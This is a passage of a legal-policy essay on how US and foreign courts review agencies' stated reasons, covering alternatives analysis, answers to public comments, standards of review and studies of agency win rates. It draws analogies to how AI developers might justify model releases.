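Courts long disagreed over how closely to check these statements. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a plan by a group of Utah counties to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses new railways, approved the plan after holding six public meetings, collecting more than 1,900 comments and producing a statement of over 3,600 pages. The appeals court in Washington cancelled the approval because the Board had not fully analysed the extra oil drilling and refining that the railway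 might encourage.

The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on NEPA. The agency decides how much detail a statement needs, which alternatives are feasible and how far to trace indirect effects. Judges should not interfere as long as those choices stay within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Kavanaugh also held that the Board could leave out the effects of separate projects, such as oil wells, that it did not regulate. The other three participating justices agreed with the result but not with his opinion.

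Kavanaugh's instructions cover alternatives as well as effects, although the dispute was only about effects. He argued that strict review had led agencies to explore more options at greater length, until delay and cost stopped projects, and he listed data centers among the kinds of construction that had been harmed. Commentators at Columbia Law School were unsure whether the Court had clarified the old standard, modified it or made a new one (*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition*, 2025).

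Kavanaugh added that a project need not lose its approval because of a flawed statement unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused approval if the statement had been fuller. In *Regents*, by contrast, the Court sent the decision back without asking whether the department would have kept any part of DACA. The cases are consistent if omitting an option matters more than discussing it too briefly. Duke's memorandum did not discuss keeping forbearance, while the Board's statement identified the drilling and refining and gave reasons for not analyzing them further.

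Someone applying *Seven County* to AI would have to decide which later harms count as effects of the release. A developer might argue that misuse of its model is a separate project run by other people. The comparison with the railway is weak where the company hosts the model, because it can filter requests and close accounts, whereas the Board had no authority over oil wells. The comparison is stronger once a company has published a model's weights and lost that control, though it lost control by choosing to publish.

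### Showing that milder measures will not work

Some statutes go beyond asking for a discussion of alternatives. They forbid an official to use a drastic power unless milder ones are inadequate.

Title 41 of the U.S. Code (*Public Contracts*) lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier of information technology that poses a security risk. Except in urgent cases, the supplier first gets notice and 30 days to respond, during which it can propose a less severe measure. The agency head must then find in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Title 10, §3252 requires the same finding for military purchases, and the finding became an issue in 2026 when the government acted against the AI company Anthropic.

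An official could write that finding in one sentence, copied from the statute. But Title 41 also requires a notice to Congress that discusses which less intrusive measures the agency considered and why they were not reasonably available. An agency could not write that discussion if it had considered no such measures.

Judges have had to distinguish real comparisons of alternatives from boilerplate most often in wiretap cases. Since 1968, federal investigators who want to listen to calls have had to explain why ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. In the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Blackmon* (2001), the FBI had given this explanation for tapping one drug suspect in Los Angeles, then reused the text almost word for word for another, Rodney Blackmon.

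The second application stated that Blackmon and his associates had exposed surveillance teams on several occasions. The majority read the record as showing that no surveillance of Blackmon had ever failed and that agents had informants watching who entered his apartment. The application also said the informants knew little, although one had seen Blackmon preparing cocaine and several had bought drugs from him under FBI control. With those statements removed, the rest "would be true of any narcotics investigation". The court threw out the wiretap evidence and reversed the conviction.

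Judge Kim Wardlaw dissented, noting that the application had disclosed most of the facts the majority used against it. The application also described gang lookouts with walkie-talkies and an apartment deep inside a housing project, where agents could not watch from the street. On her account, the FBI had specific reasons but mixed them with stock phrases. Even so, the copied text made it hard for a judge reading the application to tell which sentences were about Blackmon.

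The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Surveillance*, an archived manual for prosecutors, gives the example of ruling out undercover agents. An application for surveillance must show that the particular suspects deal only with people they know, not just that crime families in general deal only with trusted associates. Investigators need not have tried every method, but they must have a reason specific to the case for each one they ruled out.

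The same check works on a company's explanation. "A staged release would delay benefits to users" is true of any model. A reviewer could investigate a more specific claim and find it false, such as "We tested a staged release with 200 customers, and they did not use the model in the ways that worry us, so a longer stage would teach us little."

### What a comparison contains

No single case sets out the parts of an adequate comparison. The closest thing to a checklist was in the 1978 NEPA regulations issued by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body. They required agencies to discuss each option they studied in detail fully enough for readers to compare its merits, and to explain briefly why they had dropped the others. The Council withdrew the regulations in 2025, but the statute and the court decisions still support the same basic structure.

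The first element is the list of options: the proposal, doing nothing, any separable part of the current policy, any option a statute names and any serious suggestion from outside. Each option must be specific enough to assess, such as "the same model without the ability to run code unattended". "More safeguards" is too vague, as "energy conservation" was in *Vermont Yankee* (1978).

The decision-maker then applies the same criteria to every option. Duke's decision also failed here, because the legal objection had been developed for the benefits, but she ended the forbearance too. A developer makes a similar mistake if it counts lost revenue against a delay but ignores the risk of misuse when assessing an immediate release. The criteria can include cost and speed, and the options can differ in safety, but the developer has to assess each option against all of the criteria.

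Finally, the decision-maker records a reason for rejecting each option not chosen. One sentence may be enough for a remote option, while an option already in use needs a fuller answer that includes the evidence against it. The reason should refer to the criteria, so that a reader can see whether the option failed on safety, cost or feasibility, and can reopen the question if the relevant facts change.

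## What counts as an answer to public comments?

An agency that proposes a rule must answer the significant comments it receives. A comment is significant if, were it correct, it would require a change in the proposal. The Administrative Procedure Act does not spell out this duty. It requires only that the statement accompanying a final rule follow "consideration of the relevant matter presented". Levin (2025) points out in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* that an official could consider an objection without replying in writing.

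Judges developed the duty to answer comments from that phrase over several decades. In 1968 the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that the agency's statement should let judges see which major issues the public had raised and "why the agency reacted to them as it did".

### From a short phrase to a duty

People cannot usefully criticise evidence they have not seen, so a duty to respond to comments achieves little unless the agency must also disclose its evidence. The D.C. Circuit addressed both duties in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of raw material. It relied on its own tests at existing plants, but did not release the details until April 1972, four months after adopting the rule.

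One cement company then gave the data to Ralph Striker, an engineer who knew the industry's pollution controls. The EPA had reported emissions of 0.202 pounds per ton at a plant in Pennsylvania. Striker found fault with the sampling and calculated that the true figure was about 0.404, which would put the plant well over the limit that it was supposed to prove achievable.

The court sent the file back so that the EPA could consider this criticism. The EPA added Striker's analysis to the file but did not reply to it. Its lawyers then argued that the tests had not been the main basis for the rule, although the agency's published statements had relied on them. Judge Harold Leventhal refused to let the lawyers replace the agency's reasons and sent the case back again for a response.

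Leventhal wrote that an agency should generally disclose the basis of a rule when it proposes the rule, and should not depend on data "known only to the agency". He also wrote that an agency need not answer a critic who merely points out a mistake in a test. The critic must show why the mistake could have affected the result, as Striker did.

If an AI developer published only a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge, without the questions or the grading method, an outside engineer could not recalculate the score. The developer might have good reason to keep the questions secret, but it could still show them to a few vetted critics.

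An agency can also reply at length and still fail to address the objection. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule for hot-smoked fish after several cases of botulism, a severe form of food poisoning. Processors had to heat every fish to 180°F for 30 minutes, or to 150°F if they used more salt. Nova Scotia Food Products, which smoked whitefish, had warned that high heat would "completely destroy the product" for some species. The Interior Department's fisheries bureau doubted that one standard could work commercially for every species. It suggested combining lower temperatures with salt and nitrite, a preservative, an approach the FDA had already accepted for chub.

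The FDA answered that its process was "the safest now known" and that the industry needed standards without further delay. It did not address whether anyone could sell whitefish cooked that way, or why the solution for chub would not work more widely. The government sued the company in 1976 for breaking the rule. In *U.S. v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp* (1977), the Second Circuit held the rule invalid as applied to the company because the agency had left "vital questions" from the comments unanswered. The FDA had responded to an objection about feasibility by talking about safety. It could have conceded that the rule might end the sale of hot-smoked whitefish and explained why the danger of botulism justified that.

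For decades, courts treated an agency's failure to answer an objection mainly as a sign that its rule was arbitrary. In 2015, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* described answering as a required step in making a rule. The case concerned letters in which the Labor Department had changed its view on overtime pay for mortgage-loan officers, but while summarising the rulemaking procedure, the Court wrote that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments". Lower courts have since relied on that remark without hesitation, according to Levin, although critics doubt that the Act's text supports such duties. Agencies now expect to write responses even for rules that nobody is likely to challenge.

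### A plan for 23 states

In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court divided sharply over how to apply the duty to answer comments. The case concerned ground-level ozone, a pollutant that harms health and drifts across state borders. The Clean Air Act requires each state to stop its polluters from contributing significantly to bad air in downwind states. Each state writes its own plan for doing this, and the EPA must impose a federal plan if the state's plan falls short. In 2022 the EPA proposed to reject more than 20 state plans and to put 23 states under one federal plan.

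Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, described how the EPA had set the limits. The agency listed measures that power plants and factories could take and estimated what each would cost per ton of reduction in nitrogen oxides, gases that help form ozone. It then predicted how much each measure would cut emissions in the upwind states and improve the air downwind. Finally, it looked for the "knee in the curve", the cost per ton beyond which extra spending would bring very little improvement, and required polluters in every covered state to take the measures at or below that cost.

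Many commenters thought the EPA was wrong to reject the state plans. One industry group, the Air Stewardship Coalition, added that if the EPA changed its decision on any of those plans, it would have to "conduct a new assessment and modeling of contribution" and take comments on the findings. Gorsuch read this as a warning that limits calculated for 23 states might not suit a smaller group. States differ in their industries and existing controls, so if some left the group, the point where more spending on controls would cut little more pollution might shift.

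By the time the EPA issued the final plan in 2023, appeals courts had suspended its rejection of four states' plans. The EPA responded to the comments with a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a rule in force if part of it is invalidated. The plan would "continue to be implemented" in whichever states remained. After further court orders, the plan no longer applied to 12 of the 23 states, which accounted for more than 70% of the emissions it was meant to address. Some of the remaining states, along with companies and trade groups, asked the courts to suspend the plan.

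By five votes to four, the Supreme Court barred the EPA from enforcing the plan against the challengers while their lawsuit continued. The majority thought the challengers would probably win, but did not finally rule the plan unlawful. Gorsuch accepted that the clause proved the EPA had known about the problem, but wrote that "awareness is not itself an explanation". The EPA had defended the clause by citing public health and the need for people to plan ahead. Those were reasons to want the plan to survive, but they did not show that the same measures would still be cost-effective in 11 states. At the hearing, the government's lawyer could not say for certain that the EPA would get the same result if it repeated the calculation for a single state.

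Gorsuch called this conclusion narrow. The EPA had to explain why it expected the plan to remain cost-effective if it covered only some of the states, but it did not have to analyse every possible combination of them.

### The case for the EPA

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, denied that anyone had clearly raised the point. The Clean Air Act generally bars objections in court unless somebody raised them with "reasonable specificity" during the comment period. The coalition's sentence came from a section complaining that the EPA had proposed a federal plan before it finished ruling on the state plans. Barrett read it as an objection to the order of events. The sentence did not mention states leaving a finished plan or suggest that the limits would then change. The EPA had read the comment the same way and replied that a 2024 deadline for cleaner air left it no time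 to wait.

Gorsuch replied that the order of events mattered only because some states might turn out not to belong in the plan. He thought it was enough that the EPA had notice of the substance of the objection.

Barrett also argued that the limits did not depend on how many states took part. The EPA appeared to have set them from national data on what each technology costs and achieves. For power plants, it had estimated from such data that fully running pollution controls already in place would cost about $1,600 per ton. If the limits were set this way, a power plant in Ohio faces the same limit whether or not Texas is in the plan. Barrett thought the state-by-state modelling that Gorsuch cited came later, as a check that the plan did not demand more cuts than the downwind states needed. A plan that passed this check with 23 states would also pass with fewer.

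Gorsuch pointed to passages in which the EPA seemed to have used state data in choosing the limits. He also declined to consider the argument because the government had not made it. Barrett answered that the challengers had not settled on their own theory until the hearing, and that the EPA had less than two weeks to respond to their applications.

Barrett also argued that the omission had done no harm. The Clean Air Act allows a court to cancel a rule for a procedural error only if there is a substantial likelihood that the rule would have been significantly different without the error. When the EPA refused to reconsider the plan in April 2024, it explained at length why the number of states did not affect the limits. Barrett saw no reason to think that a fuller answer in 2023 would have changed anything.

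Judging from the two opinions, Barrett seems to have the better account of how the EPA set the limits. *Ohio v. EPA and the Future of APA Arbitrariness Review* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2024) also finds her opinion more convincing, though not on the basis of a study of the record, and considers Gorsuch generous to the commenters and strict with the agency. But Barrett had to piece her account together from scattered passages and technical documents, and she wrote only that the limits "appear" not to depend on the number of states. A paragraph in the final rule could have settled the matter. The majority treated the EPA's April 2024 explanation as an after-the-fact justification and did not weigh it.

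The decision gives agencies a reason to answer the most damaging reading of a comment as well as the most natural one. According to a commentary published by the Federalist Society, challengers now need only find a comment, not necessarily their own, that fairly put the agency on notice. This makes it harder for an agency to avoid answering an objection on a technicality, but it also rewards lawyers who search thousands of pages for a sentence they can reinterpret later.

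### Which comments need an answer

Courts usually ask whether a comment is relevant and whether accepting it would require the agency to change the rule. Striker's analysis easily meets both tests, because a corrected figure of 0.404 would remove much of the support for a limit of 0.30. When mining companies complained that the EPA had miscounted inactive mines, an appeals court held in 1992 that the number was irrelevant, because the rule depended on whether water running off those mines was likely to be contaminated.

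An agency need not answer comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long document about something else. These exceptions can be hard to apply, and two appeals courts disagreed about whether the same comment fell within them. Landowners can claim a tax deduction for permanently giving up the right to develop their land. A Treasury regulation set how much of the proceeds a conservation charity must receive if the restriction later becomes unworkable and the land is sold. The New York Land Conservancy warned in a comment that the terms might discourage donors. In 2021 the Eleventh Circuit held that the Treasury had answered too briefly. A year later the Sixth Circuit held that no answer was necessary, because the conservancy had expressed general concerns and "left Treasury to guess" how they related to the proceeds rule.

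Some scholars think judges should ask whether a comment might have changed the agency's mind. Levin objected that almost any comment might have, and that officials know their own minds better than judges do. He thought judges should ask whether a reasonable agency could have overlooked the comment.

An adequate answer deals with the substance of the objection. Stating that the agency considered every comment is not enough, nor is mentioning that a letter cited certain laws without discussing its argument. The agency can answer similar objections together, and it does not have to agree with them or name the people who raised them.

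The EPA gave an answer of this kind in its ozone plan. Some commenters wanted the agency to calculate power plant limits using data from only the states the plan covered. The agency replied that it was trying to measure what a technology could achieve, that the largest possible data set was best for this, and that it had used the same approach in earlier rules. A reader can dispute each of those reasons, but has no reasons to dispute in a bare statement that the plan will continue.

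A developer could easily repeat the severability mistake. Suppose it justifies a release by the combined effect of a filter, identity checks and account monitoring, and a critic asks what happens if users learn to evade the filter. Replying that the other safeguards will remain in place would be true but would not answer the question. The developer would need to show that identity checks and monitoring could keep the risk acceptable without the filter, or say what it would do if they could not.

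Agencies also learn from public comments which issues matter. A 2011 bill that passed the House of Representatives but never became law would have made agencies discuss a fixed checklist of considerations in every rulemaking. The American Bar Association's administrative law section argued that this was unnecessary, since the people affected have every incentive to raise the important points. Developers do not usually run a comment period before a release, so a checklist might be more useful for them than for agencies. They could also publish their plans and invite objections, but then they would have to handle the volume of responses.

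### Mass comments and AI

Some proposed rules attract hundreds of thousands or even millions of comments, many of them copies of a form letter. In 2011 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, concluded that a person does not have to read each identical or nearly identical comment. Agencies use software to sort comments. They also use AI to analyse them, according to law professor Cary Coglianese, who spoke on a panel reported in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

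This works because the duty to respond depends on the content of an objection, however many people send it. Ten thousand copies of a letter opposing a pipeline may raise one issue, or none that needs an answer, while a single engineer's letter may require several pages of response. The number of letters may still matter to politicians, and to an agency that wants to know how unpopular a proposal is, but only if real people sent them.

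By June 2026 that had become doubtful for some proposals. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), quoting Bloomberg, reported that energy projects and green regulations had drawn large numbers of comments, often written with automation or AI, and that some agencies were considering new systems to screen them. Other proceedings seem largely unaffected. For the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, researchers ran every comment in two Federal Communications Commission proceedings through an AI detector and found that AI had written very few. One of the proceedings had only 61 comments, so it was hardly a likely target for a mass campaign. (Anthropic's Claude wrote the post.)

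Screening out AI-written comments would fit badly with the significance test, which requires an agency to answer an accurate criticism of its data whoever or whatever drafted it. It could also exclude people who used AI to understand a technical proposal. *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) noted that language models might help ordinary citizens take part in a process that well-funded groups have long dominated, but might equally widen the gap if those groups use the models better. A U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), would help agencies manage mass and computer-generated comments, and its drafters said they did not mean to discourage mass comments. *No Further Comment* (Balla and Bunea, 2026) accepted that the comment process may need sensible reform but warned that some current changes threaten practices that support good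 government.

Form letters are easy to handle because they are alike. But AI can produce thousands of different comments, each with its own plausible technical objection and citations. An agency cannot dismiss these as duplicates, and many would be too specific to dismiss as vague. Scholars already worried that well-funded groups could gain an advantage by burying an agency in detailed submissions, and AI makes that much cheaper. Leventhal's requirement that critics show why an alleged mistake matters offers some protection, but agency staff still have to check whether each critic's argument is sound.

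## How strictly do courts review reasons, and do decisions improve?

How much time an agency must spend explaining the evidence, comparing alternatives and answering comments depends on how closely judges will read the result. Lawyers call the demanding version of the arbitrary-and-capricious test "hard look review", because the court checks that the agency took a hard look at the problem. They usually trace it to the seatbelt case of June 1983. Less than three weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had applied the arbitrary-and-capricious test far more gently to a prediction about nuclear waste.

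### Predictions at the edge of science

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US power reactors, had to consider the environmental effects of a plant's waste before approving the plant. To avoid assessing these effects anew for every plant, it adopted a table of standard figures, which assumed that certain wastes would never leak once buried in salt beds. Nobody had yet built such a repository, and the federal appeals court in Washington found the "zero-release" assumption arbitrary.

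In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential". She also relied on two more specific grounds: the Commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and judged it too small to change any licensing decision, and the table overstated some other effects. The Commission's case would have been weaker if it had hidden its doubts.

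O'Connor distinguished scientific predictions from "simple findings of fact". A decision to release an AI model involves both. The developer predicts how people will use the model, and it also reports facts that a reviewer can check, such as whether a filter blocked 90% of dangerous requests in testing. A court that followed *Baltimore Gas* could accept the developer's forecast and still reject the release because the developer had misreported the test.

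### The case for lighter review

In *Thin Rationality Review* (2016), Gersen and Vermeule argued that *Baltimore Gas* describes the Supreme Court's practice better than the seatbelt case does, and they defended that practice. Agencies never have enough time, money or information, so they can have good reasons for not looking for the best answer. If an agency must set a pollution limit this year, and the study that would identify the best figure would take five years, it can rationally pick a figure without showing that it is the best one. Gersen and Vermeule called a reason for deciding without complete first-order reasons a second-order reason.

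On their view, an agency must still act on reasons, but it need not always compare its choice with other options or quantify costs and benefits. They added that experts sometimes know things they cannot explain to a judge without distorting them. The test would then catch only decisions with no real reason behind them. Their example is *Judulang v. Holder* (2011), which concerned a policy for deciding which long-term residents could ask for relief from deportation. The policy depended on whether two parts of the immigration statute used matching categories, which had nothing to do with whether a person deserved to stay. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the duty to explain is "not a high bar, but it is an unwavering one".

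Even thin review can be useful, because outsiders can check second-order reasons too. If a developer said it had stopped testing because three more months of work would probably not change the result, a reviewer could ask what the earlier tests had found and whether the remaining ones would really take three months. The argument for thin review also fits companies less well than agencies, because Congress sets an agency's budget and often its deadlines, while a developer mostly sets its own. A shortage of time is therefore a poor excuse if the developer caused it by choosing an early launch date.

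The appeal to knowledge that experts cannot communicate is harder to accept. An experienced engineer may sense that a model is behaving oddly without being able to explain why, but if a company could rely on such knowledge whenever a question was difficult, the duty to explain would no longer apply to the decisions that need it most.

### England, the European Union and Canada

English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions, but many statutes do, and judges add other duties case by case. In *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), four prisoners serving life sentences for murder wanted to know how the Home Secretary had fixed the minimum time each had to serve. The minister consulted the judges but could depart from their advice, and the prisoners learned only the final figure. Lord Mustill confirmed that no general duty existed, but held that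 fairness required reasons here. A prisoner who knew only the figure had almost no way to tell whether the minister had made a mistake that a court could correct.

English judges have been less willing to demand reasons for expert judgments. Soon after *Doody*, the High Court refused to make a funding body explain the low rating it had given a dental institute's research, because it considered the rating a matter of academic judgment. On that approach, a developer might not have to give reasons for its assessment of its own model, because the assessment is technical.

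Under Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, "legal acts shall state the reasons on which they are based". The rule covers legislation as well as individual decisions, whereas the US Congress does not have to explain its statutes. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can annul an act for inadequate reasons, but the stated reasons do not have to address every fact and argument.

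In 1991 the European Court of Justice applied the duty to a technical decision about a microscope. The Technical University of Munich had imported the microscope from Japan, and the European Commission refused to exempt it from customs duty on the ground that a European model would do. The court accepted that the Commission had discretion over such questions, but held that this made careful examination and adequate reasons more important. It found the Commission's work inadequate on both counts. The court asked for more explanation because it could not easily check the technical answer itself, whereas English judges had treated expertise as a ground for asking for less.

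In Canada, the reasons an official must give depend on what the person stands to lose. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living there under false identities. In 2014 an official cancelled his citizenship certificate, relying on an exception to citizenship by birth for children of a foreign government's employees. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019) the Supreme Court of Canada found the decision unreasonable because the official had not addressed strong legal grounds for limiting the exception to children of parents with diplomatic immunity. The Court wrote that when a decision has severe effects on someone, the reasons given to that person "must reflect the stakes". It declined to send the case back because it saw only one reasonable answer.

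*Baltimore Gas* calls for looser review when a question is difficult, and *Vavilov* calls for stricter review when the consequences are serious. Releasing a model that might help someone make a pathogen is difficult to assess and could have grave consequences, so the two cases support opposite approaches. The Munich case suggests a way to reconcile them. A reviewer could leave the forecast to the developer but require a full account of how the developer reached it and what the developer would do if it proved wrong. *Vavilov* does not apply directly, however, because the Canadian duty protects an identifiable person, while a release puts people at risk whom nobody can name in advance.

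### How often agencies win

US researchers have tried to measure how strict judges are by counting how often agencies win. Gersen and Vermeule found 64 cases since the 1982 term in which the Supreme Court ruled on the merits of a claim that an agency had acted arbitrarily. Agencies lost five on that ground alone, a win rate of 92%. They lost three more partly on statutory grounds, and counting those lowers the rate to about 88%. The count ended before the government lost the cases on the census, DACA and the ozone plan.

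Agencies do worse in the federal appeals courts, which hear far more cases. *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (Miles and Sunstein, 2008) studied 653 appeals court decisions from 1996 to 2006 and found that agencies won 64% of them. But 554 of those cases came from the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions and, unusually, makes policy by deciding individual cases. Gersen and Vermeule pointed out that the EPA, the other agency in the sample, won nearly 80%.

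Appeals courts can still be severe. In 2011 the court in Washington struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that would have let shareholders put their own board candidates before other shareholders, faulting the commission for not trying hard enough to estimate the economic effects. Gersen and Vermeule considered the ruling an outlier and a mistake, because the effects depended on how companies and investors would respond to the rule and to each other.

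The legal test a court applies seems to make little difference to the result, although the evidence is mixed. In 2010 the legal scholar David Zaring combined earlier studies and found that agencies won about 70% of the time under every standard of review. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* reported almost the same figure, 71%, for 1,558 agency readings of statutes that appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Those cases cited *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. But in that sample, agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when the court applied *Chevron* than when it did not.

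In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) used language models, checked against the work of legal experts, to classify outcomes in a body of about 500,000 published federal cases going back to 1875. The rules on how far courts should defer to agencies' legal interpretations changed several times in that period, but he found no consistent link between the rules and how often agencies won. He suggested that judges lack the staff and time to reconsider most decisions from scratch, and that in the few cases they care about, the rules are flexible enough to allow either result. His evidence concerns the meaning of statutes, so it bears only indirectly on how courts review reasons.

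These figures don't directly measure how strict the courts are. Agencies may prepare more carefully when they expect strict judges and take more risks when they expect lenient ones, so the win rate could settle near 70% either way. The Supreme Court figure is also biased because government lawyers choose which defeats to appeal and tend to choose strong cases. Gersen and Vermeule acknowledged these problems but doubted that they explained a pattern so stable across different legal tests.

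### The politics of the judges

Win rates can also hide large differences between judges. Sunstein and Miles (2009), in *Depoliticizing Administrative Law*, describe how they classified the 653 cases. They generally counted an agency's decision as liberal if a company had challenged it and conservative if a union or public interest group had. They read every case, reversed the label in fewer than a dozen where it was plainly wrong, and dropped about ten they could not classify. Then they compared the votes of judges appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents.

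| Judges appointed by | Voted to uphold liberal decisions | Voted to uphold conservative decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic presidents | 72% | 55% |
| Republican presidents | 58% | 72% |

Appeals courts usually sit in panels of three. Panels of three Democratic appointees upheld liberal decisions 43 percentage points more often than conservative ones, while panels of three Republican appointees upheld liberal decisions 29 points less often than conservative ones. The gap between Democratic and Republican appointees was much smaller on mixed panels. Sunstein and Miles suggested that like-minded judges push one another towards more extreme positions, while a judge from the other side can draw attention to a weak argument.

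The study has limits. Employers brought the great majority of the labour cases, so at most about 80 of the 653 decisions were conservative. Sunstein and Miles also had no independent measure of which decisions were arbitrary, so the difference could reflect better judgment by one party's appointees. But the two groups favoured opposite results, so they cannot both have been applying the test neutrally.

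Strauss, a Columbia law professor replying to the original study, doubted that the doctrine was at fault. He thought the underlying problems were old and that the seatbelt case had struck a more reasonable balance between judges and officials than the study implied. The finding about panels partly supports him, because the same legal test produced much less partisan results when panels were politically mixed. The choice of reviewers may therefore matter as much as the wording of the test.

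### What agencies do after losing

An agency that loses in court can often reach the same result again with better reasons, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did in 1947. But in a 1990 study of federal appeals court cases, Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found that challengers eventually won major changes in about 40% of the decisions that courts sent back to agencies.

In *Remand and Dialogue in Administrative Law*, Walker and Saywell (2021) used a freedom of information request to obtain immigration decisions that appeals courts had returned to the US Justice Department's immigration tribunals. About half of the immigrants won on at least one of the returned issues, and about 20% were refused relief. The rest were harder to classify, partly because officials had closed 16% of the cases without a final ruling. The Board of Immigration Appeals, the highest of those tribunals, discussed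 the court's reasoning in nearly 80% of its new decisions, but at length in only about a quarter.

The process took 2.2 years on average and reached few people. Appeals courts reviewed about 5,000 immigration cases a year, less than 2% of those the tribunals decided. Walker and Saywell argued that courts should use the cases they review to correct faults across the whole system, which depends on the tribunals applying rulings to people who never went to court. The immigrants in the sample may also have had stronger cases than most, and 92% had lawyers.

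A decision can survive review once it has better support, as happened in a series of fuel economy cases. The road-safety regulator had kept a standard of 27.5 miles per gallon for 1990 model year cars. Opponents argued that manufacturers would respond by making smaller cars, in which more people would die. The appeals court in Washington had accepted the regulator's answer to this objection for earlier model years, but in 1992 it rejected the answer for 1990 and called the regulator's reasoning "statistical legerdemain". The regulator gathered more evidence and kept the standard. In 1995 the court upheld it because no manufacturer had offered evidence that the standard would make large cars scarcer or more expensive, though the court was still unhappy with how the regulator had handled one study.

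The standard did not change, but the later decision rested on better evidence about the safety risk. Bull and Ellig (2018), in *Statutory Rulemaking Considerations and Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, thought the judges in 1992 had also been stricter than their colleagues in the other rulings.

Bull and Ellig also looked for such improvements across many rules, using scores that the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, had given to the economic analysis behind 130 major regulations proposed between 2008 and 2013. Some parts of the analysis, including the treatment of costs and benefits, scored higher when an appeals court had previously examined the agency's work on a similar rule. This is the most direct evidence that review improves agencies' work, but it is a correlation, and courts may see more cases from agencies that already have strong economics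 staff. The scores also measure the quality of the analysis, not whether the regulation did any good.

The strictness of review also depended on the statute's wording. In 33 appeals court opinions, Bull and Ellig found that judges looked closely at the economics when a statute listed the costs and benefits to consider. When it only required the agency to "consider" costs or choose something "feasible", judges' scrutiny ranged from examining everything to examining almost nothing. Agencies also wrote better analyses under the more specific statutes. A law that required AI developers to "consider safety" would probably be enforced with similar unevenness, whereas one that listed the risks and alternatives to assess would give developers and judges clear criteria.

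### Does review slow agencies down?

The main argument against strict review is that it makes agencies slow and timid, a problem legal scholars call ossification. If judges may strike down a rule over one unanswered objection, officials will spend years protecting every rule from attack, or will stop making rules. In 1990 the law professors Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that this had happened to the road-safety regulator. After courts rejected some of its rules for new cars, it turned to recalls of defective ones, which courts were more willing to uphold. *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (2016) attributed most of the burdens that courts have placed on rulemaking to arbitrariness review, and argued that they had weakened protection for workers and the environment.

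Researchers who counted rules found less evidence of delay. One study found that the EPA took about a year and a half on average to complete a rule. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2010) found that agencies issued large numbers of rules fairly quickly, and that extra procedural requirements did not generally slow them down. They later studied Interior Department rules issued between 1950 and 1990 and called the evidence for ossification mixed and relatively weak. Gersen and Vermeule drew on this research to argue that arbitrariness review, like a phantom, "can scare, but rarely hurts".

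Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, responded to the Interior Department study by arguing that ossification is real but mainly affects the small share of rules that are important and controversial. Long delays in those few can be hard to see in data that includes thousands of routine rules. Counts of finished rules also omit rules that officials never started because they feared losing in court. The Yackees' findings are good evidence that review does not paralyse agencies in general, but they do not rule out serious delay in the most contested cases.

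Releases of frontier AI models are more like those contested cases than like routine rules. Even a year and a half would be longer than developers usually leave between major models. But agencies spend much of their time on public comments and clearance within the government, and a developer that only had to publish its reasons would need neither. It could also write most of its explanation while running its tests, but a duty to invite and answer objections before release would add more delay.

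### Will the demanding version survive?

The Supreme Court could also weaken hard look review. Many judges are now textualists, who try to decide cases strictly by the words of a statute, and neither "arbitrary" nor "capricious" refers to comparing alternatives or answering comments. Brett Kavanaugh made a related argument as an appeals court judge in 2008, after amateur radio operators complained that the Federal Communications Commission had withheld parts of the staff studies it used to support a rule. He agreed that precedent required disclosure, but wrote that the *Portland Cement* rule, which makes agencies disclose their data, stood on "a shaky legal foundation". The Administrative Procedure Act does not mention such disclosure, and the Supreme Court had said in *Vermont Yankee* that courts may not add to the Act's procedures.

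In a January 2026 essay, *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, Pierce warned that Kavanaugh, now a justice, could use the same reasoning against the seatbelt decision. In 1935, eleven years before Congress passed the Act, the Supreme Court upheld an order because the government's lawyers could suggest a plausible justification for it. The agency did not have to make findings or explain itself. If the Act adopted that understanding of "arbitrary", Pierce argued, the Court has a good textual case for abandoning the demanding test.

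The textual grounds for keeping the test are stronger than Pierce allowed. The 1935 case, *Pacific States Box & Basket Co. v. White*, was a constitutional challenge to a state's order on berry containers, so it is an uncertain guide to how Congress expected courts to review federal agencies. Three years before the Act, the Court had already refused in *Chenery* to accept reasons that an agency had not given itself. The history supports a duty to state reasons at the time of the decision more strongly than it supports the detailed requirements that later courts added.

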